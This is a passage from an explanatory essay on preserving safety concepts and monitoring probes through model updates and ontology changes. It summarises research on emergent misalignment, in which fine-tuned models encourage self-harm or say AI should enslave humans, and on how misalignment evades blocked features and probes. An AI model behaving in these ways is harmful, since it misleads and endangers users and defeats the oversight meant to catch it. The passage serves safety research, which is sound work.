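The benefit may come from combining several layers, since a version that used one layer at a time usually lost more than ordinary probes on the larger model. An ordinary probe that reads all six layers at once would be a useful comparison. The benefit does not seem to come from rotations cancelling out, because Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' old activations in these tests, and recomputing them with the updated model often made the best version worse.

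### Training new representations for old readouts

Developers can also train the new model so that the old readout works without repair. The idea comes from image search, where a company may have stored representations of billions of images. If a new model's representations cannot be compared with the stored ones, the company has to process every image again.

Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, avoided this by training the new representation φ to minimise

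L(c_new, φ) + λ L(c_old, φ),

where L is the classification loss, c_new is a new classifier, and c_old is the old model's classifier, which stays frozen. The second term directly rewards readout preservation.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on face recognition, using an old model trained on half of the people in a dataset and new models trained on all of them. The old model recognised 77.9% of matching pairs of faces. They then compared new representations with old ones. An independently trained new model recognised no pairs, and one penalised for departing from the old activations recognised 3.1%. A new model trained with the frozen classifier in its loss recognised 80.3%. Penalising changes in the activations therefore worked much worse than using the frozen classifier, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too restrictive.

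Compatibility slightly reduced performance. When both representations came from the new model, it recognised 85.4% of pairs, compared with 87.0% for an unconstrained model. *Prototype Perturbation for Relaxing Alignment Constraints in Backward-Compatible Learning* (2025) addresses this trade-off by loosening the compatibility requirement.

Adding dimensions is closer to conservative extension. If the old model represents both wolves and huskies as (1, 0), a new model restricted to the same two dimensions must change at least one of those representations to separate them. A new model with a third dimension can represent wolves as (1, 0, 1) and huskies as (1, 0, −1), and an old readout that uses only the first two coordinates still gives the same outputs.

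In the extreme case, a developer could keep the whole old representation and append a whole new one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BT^2*, point out that this is perfectly compatible but requires running both models on every query, and that the representation grows quickly over repeated updates. Their method instead adds only a few dimensions to hold the part of the new representation that disagrees with the old one. It separates out that part using learned rotations, which lose no information.

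In one experiment, the new model had a different architecture from the old model and learned twice as many image classes. The table shows how often the best match for a new image belonged to the right class. The old model alone scored 43.1%.

| Training method | Extra dimensions | New images matched with old representations | New images matched with new representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.0% | 78.0% |
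| Frozen old classifier in the loss | 0 | 41.1% | 74.8% |
| Frozen old classifier in the loss | 32 | 40.5% | 75.1% |
| Learned rotations | 8 | 50.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned rotations | 32 | 53.6% | 76.9% |
| Learned rotations | 128 | 53.4% | 77.8% |

Adding 32 dimensions alone hardly helped, because nothing in the training made the model put the incompatible information there. With learned rotations, eight dimensions were enough for good compatibility, but the new model needed many more to come close to the accuracy it reached without the constraint. *Backward-Compatible Aligned Representations via an Orthogonal Transformation Layer* (2024) also combines extra dimensions with a learned rotation.

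The strict definition of compatibility in this field requires a new representation to be at least as close as the old one was to stored images of the same class, and at least as far from those of other classes. Outputs can therefore change, and even improve. In the experiment above, new images matched the old representations better than old ones had. This is extension in the looser sense from the regression example, where only the standard stays fixed. Applying this definition to a concept such as harm would require labels that the designers trust, because the labels determine which changes count as improvements.

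Compatibility can weaken over a series of updates. Shen and colleagues trained a second face model to work with the first, and a third to work with the second. The third still worked with the first, but it recognised 54.0% of pairs, compared with 56.3% for the second. Zhou and colleagues added 32 dimensions at each update and kept every model in a series of four compatible with its predecessors. They accept that the representation keeps growing, so users will eventually have to recompute the stored images anyway.

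### What a surviving probe detects

A probe may survive an update because it detects something simpler than the concept it is named after. To check this, Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier given only the text of each prompt. On XSTest, the base models' probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 and the text classifier 0.73, so the probes were detecting more than alarming words. On prompts from OR-Bench, a different test set, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64, so the advantage was much smaller for most of the models.

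At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these harmless prompts. The AUC had barely changed, so the increase was probably due to the scores shifting relative to the threshold.

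The diamond example shows why a probe's survival is weak evidence that it detects the intended concept. If the test set contains only brilliant diamonds and dull glass, a probe that detects brilliance scores perfectly before and after the model learns chemistry, and the test doesn't show that it also classifies brilliant imitations as diamonds. Realignment would not correct this, because it recovers the old classifications, including the wrong ones.

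A probe that still works after an update shows that inputs like those in the test still differ along the probe's direction. That may be all a developer needs to monitor familiar requests. But the result doesn't show how the model represents kinds of input outside the test, such as uploaded minds when the concept is "person", or a type of attack nobody had thought of when the designers collected the prompts.

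A detector's survival also does not show that the concept still influences what the model does, as the toy network illustrated. Duan's refusal probe is stable, which is convenient for monitoring, but it also means that a developer can retrain a behaviour without the matching probe registering much change. Tsatsos did not measure behaviour, so despite the stable AUCs on XSTest, the successors could refuse many more or many fewer of the unsafe requests than the base models did.

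## How added capacity changes behaviour while old weights stay fixed

Researchers have to test the model's behaviour to find out whether a concept still plays its old role. Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad data produces broadly bad behaviour, is a useful test case. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident when they trained chat models to write insecure code. The models began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example encouraging users to hurt themselves or stating that AI should enslave humans. Most experts the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected this.

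### One added direction is enough

The original effect was hard to study because even the most affected open model gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and a third of its answers were incoherent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced cleaner examples by training models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. They asked each trained model eight open-ended questions and had another model judge the answers. Up to 40% were misaligned and 99% were coherent. All nine models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, showed the effect. After training on bad sports advice, 90% of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport.

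Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a model give misaligned answers. A single rank-1 LoRA adapter, attached to one matrix in a frozen 48-layer model, was enough. The share of misaligned answers was 9.5% with the sports data, 16% with the medical data and 21.5% with the financial data, and more than 99.5% of answers were coherent. Freezing every old weight therefore does not prevent misalignment. The low-rank restriction does not cause it, since full fine-tuning of the same model produced up to 36% misaligned answers.

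As in the earlier two-dimensional example, a rank-1 adapter adds s (a·x) b to the layer's output, where x is the layer's input, a and b are trained vectors and s is a constant. The added vector is therefore always a multiple of b, and only the multiple depends on the input. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an if-then rule, in which a detects a condition and b supplies the response.

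Suppose the later, frozen layers produce sound advice when a score is positive, and two questions each start with a score of 2. If s is 1 and each unit of b lowers the score by 1, the question with a·x = 3 drops to −1 and gets harmful advice, while the question with a·x = 1 drops to 1 and still gets sound advice.

A designer who checks only refusals may miss the damage. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice. Its answers to harmless questions became misaligned, but its results on a standard test of harmful requests showed no strong change. This is almost the reverse of Guo and colleagues' finding that harmless training data removed refusals. In Rao and colleagues' model, the concept of harm apparently still influenced refusals but had lost some of its influence over ordinary advice.

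### How much different fine-tunes have in common

To find out what changes inside misaligned models, Soligo and colleagues averaged a model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the original chat model's activations made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. The original weights could therefore already turn this direction into harmful behaviour, so fine-tuning did not have to build it from nothing.

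Removing the direction reduced misalignment from 11.25% to 1% in a model with nine rank-1 adapters trained on medical advice, and to zero when the researchers removed a separate direction at each layer. Removing the medical model's direction from a model trained on extreme sports with 336 larger adapters reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%, which suggests that different training data had led to a similar internal change.

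However, the b vector of the minimal adapter had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the direction found from the answers, so the two were almost perpendicular. Soligo and colleagues found evidence for two explanations. First, the vectors may share a small component that matters among many that do not. Removing the general direction from b alone reduced misalignment by 30%, while removing it from all the activations at that layer reduced it by 76%. Second, the vectors had similar effects on later activations, where the changes they caused had a cosine similarity of 0.42.

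Perpendicular directions can have the same effect. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but a later unit that adds the two coordinates responds equally to both. A developer who screened new adapters by comparing their weights with a known harmful direction could therefore miss an adapter that produces the same harmful behaviour.

The shared direction is also less general than it first seemed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more varied training data. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the directions found in pairs of models.

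| Base model | Training data of the two models | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice; risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice; unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice; the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The directions were similar when both datasets consisted of advice or ordinary conversation, but much less so when one consisted of code. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A safeguard built from one harmful update may therefore fail on another, or even increase misalignment.

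Li and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour after training depended on how closely a question resembled the training data. They measured the distance between the base model's activations on each question and its average activations on the training prompts. The rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the trained model's answers averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, so answers to more distant questions tended to be less harmful. This figure probably overstates how well the distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the result for the best layer. But a designer can calculate the distance before training, and could use it to decide which behaviours to test first.

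### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn to give bad advice only about medicine. In a 2026 follow-up, Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment is much easier to learn than narrow misalignment, by measures of efficiency and stability (cited in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*).

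A simple case suggests why the narrow change might be less efficient. Let x₁ be 1 for every question, and let x₂ be 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. Suppose b is fixed and the training loss is lowest when the multiplier a·x is 2. All the training questions are medical, so x is always (1, 1). The narrow solution is a = (0, 2), which gives a multiplier of 0 on every other question. But a = (1, 1) fits the training data equally well and is shorter, with length 1.41 instead of 2. Gradient descent from a = (0, 0) reaches this solution because every training input points along (1, 1). A non-medical question then gets a multiplier of 1, half that of a medical one. This also matches the finding that questions less like the training data are less affected.

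In this example, the training data do not favour limiting the change to medicine. Adding non-medical questions with good answers would favour this, but replaying good examples did not work when Azarbal and colleagues tried it in a real model.

Changing how the learning rate rises and falls during training does not seem to help much either. Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with several such schedules. No schedule made the model meaningfully better aligned without also making it learn the financial data less well. The schedules may all have led to similar solutions, so this result does not rule out finding a narrow solution by other means.

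Reversing the change can also be harder than it looks. Rao and colleagues alternated training on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to restore the model's good behaviour, and later training on risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, training on risky advice misaligned the model again, so the apparent resistance had come from this superficial difference. They also checked for a sudden turn in the adapter's vectors, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. It appeared in the first round of risky training but not in the later rounds, so it can't reliably replace testing the model's behaviour.

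### Blocking the features that control misalignment

If a few internal features control the harmful behaviour, a developer could try to keep those features from changing during training. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA. They used a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on activations from layer 20 of the model's 32 layers.

1. Compare the base model with a copy that ordinary fine-tuning has misaligned, and find the features whose average activation rose or fell most.
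2. Test whether each feature controls the behaviour, by checking that moving it one way makes the base model worse and moving it the other way makes the misaligned copy better.
3. Keep the 20 features with the strongest effects that do not make the model incoherent.
4. Fine-tune the base model again, with a penalty whenever one of these features moves from its base value in the harmful direction.
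5. Measure misalignment on prompts that played no part in choosing the features.

For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z − z_base)²,

where z is its current activation and z_base is the base model's activation on the same input. If z_base is 1, an activation of 1.5 costs 0.25 and one of 0.5 costs nothing. For a feature that falls with misalignment, the subtraction is the other way round.

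Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the features using financial advice and then applied the penalty while training on six kinds of bad advice or vulnerable code. On average, misalignment fell by 93%. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4.14% relative to training without the penalty. The test was demanding because the task was to give bad answers in one subject, and the method had to preserve that behaviour while preventing it from spreading to others.

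The choice of features mattered. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, and penalising the 20 that had changed most gave only part of the benefit. The method also balanced safety and task performance better than penalising changes in the model's outputs did.

However, these results come from a single pass through the training data. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. After two passes with a moderately strong penalty, about 32% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 40% after one pass with no penalty. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout the longer training, which means the 20 features had hardly moved in the harmful direction.

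### How the misalignment returned

One possible explanation is that the features had changed their meaning, so keeping them constant no longer preserved the behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider this less likely because the autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations well. That is fairly weak evidence, since Galichin and colleagues found that a dictionary can still reconstruct a model's activations even when its features become active on different inputs.

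Two experiments count against another possibility, that the layers after the blocked one had learned to produce the behaviour by themselves. In the first, the researchers froze layers 21 to 32, and misalignment still returned. In the second, they took a model in which misalignment had returned and, for each word it generated, replaced the activations at layer 20 with those of the base model. This eliminated misalignment without making the answers incoherent, although the later layers kept their new weights. The harmful signal must therefore have been present by layer 20.

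That leaves other features at the blocked layer or changes in earlier layers as possible routes. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on the model in which misalignment had returned, they found 20 features that could still control the behaviour, with about 60% of the original features' average effect. Blocking an enlarged set of 100 features, which drew on this second search, kept misalignment consistently lower during long training. Some of that improvement may come from blocking more features, but together the experiments are good evidence that misalignment had returned by another route.

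Suppose a model gives a harmful answer when p + q is greater than 1, where p and q are features that are both 0 in the base model. Ordinary training raises p to 2. If a penalty holds p at 0, training can raise q to 2 instead. The answer is just as harmful, and the penalty is still zero.

The same could happen if a designer fixed the features a model uses to represent harm. In a progressive network, a new column may ignore an old feature, whereas here a different feature replaces the blocked one. Fixing chosen features therefore doesn't ensure that the model will keep using them in the same way.

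### Putting the safety function in the added module

In the methods described so far, the base model contains the goal concept and the added parts learn a new task. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, Apple, 2025) reverses this arrangement. The base model performs the task, and a small added module handles safety. The module takes the base model's activations as input but sends nothing back into that model's layers, much like a new column in a progressive network.

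The simplest use of added capacity is as a classifier that flags unsafe text. Krishna and colleagues compared a linear probe with a miniature network that runs beside the base model and reads every layer. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, the miniature network's AUC was 0.93 for detecting unsafe prompts and 0.88 for detecting factual errors in summaries. The linear probe scored 0.90 and 0.83, so the extra complexity helped mainly with detecting factual errors, the harder task. A separate model about the size of the miniature network, which could not read the base model's activations, scored 0.90 and 0.61. A separate model as large as the base scored 0.90 and 0.88 but doubled the computation, while the miniature network added less than 1%.

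A second module can change the model's answers. Each module or model gives every possible next token a score, and the system combines them as

λ z_base + (1 − λ) z_safety,

where z_base holds the base model's scores and z_safety those of the safety module. In the version that worked best, the classifier sets λ. If it judges a prompt safe, λ is 1 and the base model answers alone. If it judges the prompt unsafe, λ is 0 and the safety module's scores determine the answer. On prompts that the classifier judges safe, the whole system is therefore a strict conservative extension of the base model.

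Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training. They compared ordinary LoRA safety training with two designs for the safety module, one a miniature network and the other a retrained copy of the base model's last two layers.

| System | Conversation (MT-Bench) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Harmfulness (StrongREJECT, lower is better) | Safe responses (JailbreakBench) |
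|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15% |
| LoRA safety training | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66% |
| Classifier and miniature network | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 | 74% |
| Classifier and copied layers | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55% |

The miniature network was at least as safe as LoRA training and preserved more of the base model's other abilities. The copied layers preserved those abilities almost completely but gave less protection. The base model alone answers every prompt the classifier judges safe, so the remaining losses on MMLU presumably come from harmless questions it wrongly flagged.

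This design makes the role of the safety concept much easier to check, because an explicit rule connects the classifier's verdict to the answer. But if the classifier misses a harmful prompt, a base model with no safety training answers it.

### When the base model is updated

The design lets developers update the safety module without retraining the base model. Updating the base model without retraining the safety module is harder, because the classifier, like a frozen probe, reads the base model's activations. Krishna and colleagues did not test such an update, but Duan's results on frozen probes suggest that it could impair the classifier. It is unclear whether the miniature network would do better. It reads every layer, so it could combine several signals, but drift in any layer could also affect it.

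The safety module that changes the answers has the same weakness, and mixing its scores with the base model's creates another. Suppose λ is 0.5, the base model scores a harmful token 2 points above a harmless one, and the safety module scores the harmless one 3 points above the harmful one. The harmful token's combined lead is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so the harmless token scores higher. If an update raises the harmful token's lead in the base model to 4 points, its combined lead becomes 0.5 and it scores higher than the harmless token, even though the safety module's scores have not changed.

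Retraining the modules after each update takes fairly little computation. For base models with about 7 billion weights, training a classifier typically took two to three hours on a machine with eight GPUs, and training the module that changes the answers took 15 to 25 hours. Designers would then have to recheck the classifier's concept of harm. Alternatively, they could keep a frozen copy of the old base model for the modules to read, but running two full models would remove most of the computational savings.

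A progressive network would avoid this extra computation, because it already runs the old column. But if the new column wrote a program in a language the old column had never learned, a classifier attached to the old column might do little better than guess.

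## When learning changes the ontology in which the goal was stated

The methods in the previous sections add to a model while protecting what it already represents, but learning sometimes shows that what it represents is wrong. Suppose a system's theory contains the axiom that nothing is smaller than an atom, and the system then discovers electrons. An extension keeps every old axiom, so every extension of this theory, conservative or not, still proves a falsehood. To reach a true theory, the system has to give up at least this axiom, and its goal may depend on what it gives up.

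In an example from de Blanc, an agent's goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If the agent adopts quantum mechanics, its new ontology may contain no atoms in the old sense, and it is no longer obvious which states have the right temperature. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, adds goals whose object turns out not to exist, such as finding the sister of someone who has none. Pärnpuu argues that there are several problems here, some much easier than others, and that adopting a more detailed model of the same things raises different difficulties from a change in the surroundings or culture in which a concept applies.

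### Carrying a utility function across

De Blanc proposes translating the goal. The agent's utility function gives each state of the world a number for how desirable it is. If every state in the new model corresponds to one or more states in the old model, the agent can look up the old utilities.

The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. The matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and the matrix A holds the probabilities of each observation in each state. The old model has T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁.

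1. Choose a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that goes the other way.
2. Measure how well each model can simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, acting there and translating back should give the same result as acting in the new model, so ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. Likewise, φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ.
3. Measure how well the observations agree, so that A₀φ is close to A₁ and A₁ψ is close to A₀.
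4. Adjust φ and ψ to make the total mismatch as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns the corridor has five positions. The table shows the best map de Blanc's program found. The last column shows what would happen to a different goal, standing at old position 2.

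| New position | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 | Utility, goal at right end | Utility, goal at old position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over exactly, because only the right end of the new corridor has any utility. The middle of the new corridor matches no single old position, so the map splits it between two, and the second goal is half satisfied there.

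The map is less accurate about movement. An agent that moves right from new position 3 always arrives at new position 4. The map translates new position 3 into an even chance of old positions 2 and 3, and moving right changes this to an even chance of old positions 3 and 4. Translating back gives a 14% chance of new position 3, a 36% chance of position 4 and a 50% chance of position 5. The map preserved the goal because the agent's observations single out the right end. A goal that concerned the middle would depend on the least accurate part of the map.

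De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges its limits. It works only for this class of models, and the computation is impractical for large ones. Even in the corridor, the search found several different local optima, and the table shows the best of ten runs. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and does not yet handle continuous models or time steps of different lengths.

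The method also has a limit that more computing power would not remove, because it matches states by how they behave and what the agent observes. If a new model distinguishes a person from a robot that behaves exactly the same way, both will map to the old state "person" and receive the same utility. The designers may or may not want this, and the dynamics of the two models provide no evidence either way.

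### A diamond made of carbon-13

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the term model splintering for what happens when features or concepts shift as the world changes. Concept extrapolation is the ability to safely extend a concept or goal defined in one context to a more general one. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, one of the researchers behind the idea, treats all such cases as a continuum. It runs from questions with obvious answers, such as whether a repainted car is still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where it is unclear what to do.

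Armstrong's example of a diamond maker shows how soon the difficulty arises. Designers train a system to make diamonds out of carbon-12, the common form of carbon. They label these diamonds as good, and label other arrangements of carbon-12 and anything made of other elements as bad. The system then obtains some carbon-13, whose atoms have one more neutron. Two rules for valuing it fit the training data perfectly. The system could value carbon-13 whenever it has the structure of diamond, or treat it as it treats other elements and never value it.

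Conservativeness leaves the same gap here as it did in the first section, where two opposite rules about uploads were both conservative. De Blanc's method would probably give carbon-13 diamonds full value, because they behave so much like the familiar kind. Armstrong would reply that any such method only adds a hidden assumption, in this case that things that behave alike are equally valuable. A jeweller might accept that assumption, but a laboratory that needs isotopically pure diamond would not.

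One might expect that researchers should solve a simple case like this before moving on to complicated ones. Armstrong argues the opposite, because simplifying the example removes the information that could settle it. There are three ways to put some of it back:

- Making diamonds may serve a larger goal. If the aim is to make a wedding ring or to earn money for a company, the system can ask whether carbon-13 serves that aim.
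- The system may have other goals alongside this one. A system that also values beauty has some reason to accept carbon-13, and one that also values purity has some reason to exclude it. This is guidance, though not a decisive reason either way.
- The system or its designers may have preferences about how its preferences should extend to new cases.

On this view, how to handle a change of ontology is itself a question of values, and designers have to work out what answer they would want and build that in. This could lead to a regress, since "wedding" and "beauty" are concepts too and may splinter in turn. But a discovery about isotopes doesn't change the concept of a wedding, so the larger goal can settle how to interpret the smaller one as long as they don't both splinter at once. In extreme cases they might. A collection of essays also titled *Concept Extrapolation* mentions the task of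 defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields, and a change that deep could affect almost every goal a person has.

A system could also remain uncertain about which rule people want and learn from what they say and do. Learning under uncertainty usually means shifting probability among a fixed set of possible states of the world. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises the open problem of how an agent could learn under uncertainty when the definition of those states may change.

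### Open texture

Philosophers had noticed this gap by 1945, when Friedrich Waismann argued that most of our concepts of things in the world have what he called open texture. The German term means "porosity of concepts", according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object such that neither the established use of P nor any fact outside language determines whether P applies to it.

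Waismann asks whether a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, would be an extraordinary cat or a member of a new species. Nothing speakers have said or done so far answers the question. Even "gold" is open in this way, because someone might find a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it but gave off a new kind of radiation. However carefully we define the word, he writes, "we can never exclude altogether the possibility of some unforeseen situation arising".

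More precise rules can remove vagueness. For example, we can agree that a man is tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. Such rules can't remove open texture, because nobody knows in advance which cases a definition will leave unsettled. A longer definition of "harm" can settle the borderline cases its designers have thought of, but not the ones they haven't.

A common objection is that words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "water", are exceptions. On a view associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, these words refer to whatever has the same underlying nature as the familiar samples, so science will eventually settle the new cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but point out that how we classify things depends on our purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. The carbon-13 diamond supports their point,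 because the jeweller and the laboratory still have reason to classify it differently even though physics describes it completely. Science alone is even less likely to settle new cases for goal concepts such as "harm" and "person".

Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticises Waismann for conflating a point about meaning with a point about knowledge. The difference matters to a designer because more investigation may help if there is a fact about whether a new case is harmful and the system doesn't know it. If there is no such fact yet, investigation won't produce one, and somebody has to decide whether to count the case as harmful.

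Communities decide such cases all the time. Shapiro and Roberts describe how they can rule on the new case, let the old word take on several meanings, or coin new words. Simon Blackburn gives the example of "mother", which presupposed that the same woman produces the egg, carries the child and (adoption aside) raises it. Medical technology separated these roles, and people began to speak of biological and gestational mothers.

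Coining new words is the remedy that most resembles conservative extension. It lets a system describe the new case accurately, but it does not settle how a goal stated in the old word applies to that case. Suppose one woman produced the egg and another is pregnant. A medical system instructed to obtain the mother's consent could identify each woman correctly, but the instruction would not specify which one's consent to obtain.

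### What Newton's "mass" referred to

In relativity, physicists distinguish two quantities that Newton did not. An object's proper mass is the same however fast it moves. Its relativistic mass is

proper mass / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. For everyday speeds the two are almost exactly equal. At 60% of the speed of light, an object with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms.

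In 1973 Hartry Field argued that there is no fact of the matter about which of the two quantities Newton was referring to. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, the Newtonian word "mass" partially refers to both quantities and does not determinately refer to either. Some Newtonian statements are still true or false, because each has the same truth value on both readings.

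| Newtonian statement | Read as proper mass | Read as relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This stone, at rest on a balance, has a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kg | true | true | true |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | false | true | indeterminate |
| Mass does not depend on velocity | true | false | indeterminate |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass does not depend on velocity | false | false | false |

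Suppose designers with a Newtonian ontology tell a machine to keep the mass of every object in a chamber below 1.1 kilograms, and the machine then learns relativity. Following the idea of conservative extension, the designers leave "mass" in the goal unchanged and add the terms "rest mass" and "relativistic mass" beside it. Slow objects get the same verdict as before. But an object with a rest mass of 1 kilogram moving at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms, so the goal permits it if "mass" means rest mass and forbids it if "mass" means relativistic mass. The designers' earlier use of the word does not favour either reading, so they have preserved a word whose reference is now known to be indeterminate.

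No choice of meaning for "mass" keeps the whole of the old theory. If it means proper mass, the old law about momentum is false, and if it means relativistic mass, the law that mass does not depend on velocity is false.

In a neural network, the indeterminacy would be harder to see, because a frozen detector always gives some answer. One detector might estimate mass by dividing momentum by speed, while another adds up the proper masses of an object's atoms. On slow objects the two agree to many decimal places, so no test on old inputs could tell them apart. On the fast object, the first gives 1.25 and the second about 1. A designer who froze one of them would unintentionally choose between two meanings of "mass".

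Field returned to the subject in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* with a case from before Newton, when people did not distinguish mass from weight. It was therefore indeterminate which of the two "heavier than" referred to. If an object on the moon has more mass but less weight than one on Earth, there is no fact about which is heavier in the old sense. Newton in effect discovered this, and Einstein then discovered a similar indeterminacy in Newton's replacement. Our own terms may have indeterminacies that we can't yet detect. If so, designers cannot list in advance the goal concepts that will prove indeterminate, so they cannot limit their precautions to those concepts.

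Some philosophers reject Field's diagnosis and hold that Newton simply meant proper mass and had a false belief about momentum. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, agrees that definitions of scientific terms are imprecise but argues that this does not normally make their reference indeterminate. This helps in ordinary cases, but a goal concept that has to hold up under very unusual conditions needs a stronger guarantee. A designer could use Hao's proposal in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that a description of what causes certain effects can remain exactly true through a change of theory if it includes the relevant experimental conditions. For example, "mass as a balance measures it for objects at rest" would survive relativity unchanged. But that description does not cover fast objects, so the machine would have to recognise that it had left the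 range in which its goal was defined.

Kuhn was more pessimistic about translation. He argued that when a new theory replaces an old one, some statements essential to the old theory cannot be expressed in any language adequate for the new one. He ruled out mechanical translation, in which a manual specifies which expression to substitute for which without changing any truth values. De Blanc's map is close to such a manual, but it allows approximation, which Kuhn's standard does not. In the corridor, the approximation was good enough for the goal de Blanc had chosen.

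### Concepts that different ontologies must share

Much of the evidence is more encouraging. Children learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests they have already singled out most of the things a word might mean. Neural networks trained separately seem to arrive at similar representations, many of which people can interpret. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, mention both observations and ask when one agent can be certain that another agent's ontology contains its concept.

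They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between these parts with hidden variables, called latents, and the two may use quite different ones. Two conditions matter:

- Mediation: given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common.
- Redundancy: the latent can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

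A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's latent whenever Bob's satisfies mediation.

A jar holds stones, each either diamond or glass, and someone breaks two chips off one of them. A chemical test on either chip reveals the material, and in every other respect the chips are unrelated. Alice's latent is the material. It satisfies redundancy because either chip reveals it, and mediation because the chips are independent given the material. Bob thinks in terms of electrons and has no word for diamond. If his latent left the material open, he could infer from the first chip being diamond that the second was too. The chips would then not be independent given his latent, which would violate mediation. Bob's latent must therefore determine the material.

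Conversely, among latents satisfying mediation, only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use a complete description of either chip as his latent, because once he knows everything about one chip, he can learn nothing more from it about the other. For Alice's concept to be a function of Bob's latent in both cases, it must be possible to determine her concept from either chip alone, which is the redundancy condition.

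Real concepts rarely meet such conditions exactly, and the theorems allow for error. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips and records which side came up more often in each batch. The majority side is nearly always the same in both. On average, knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

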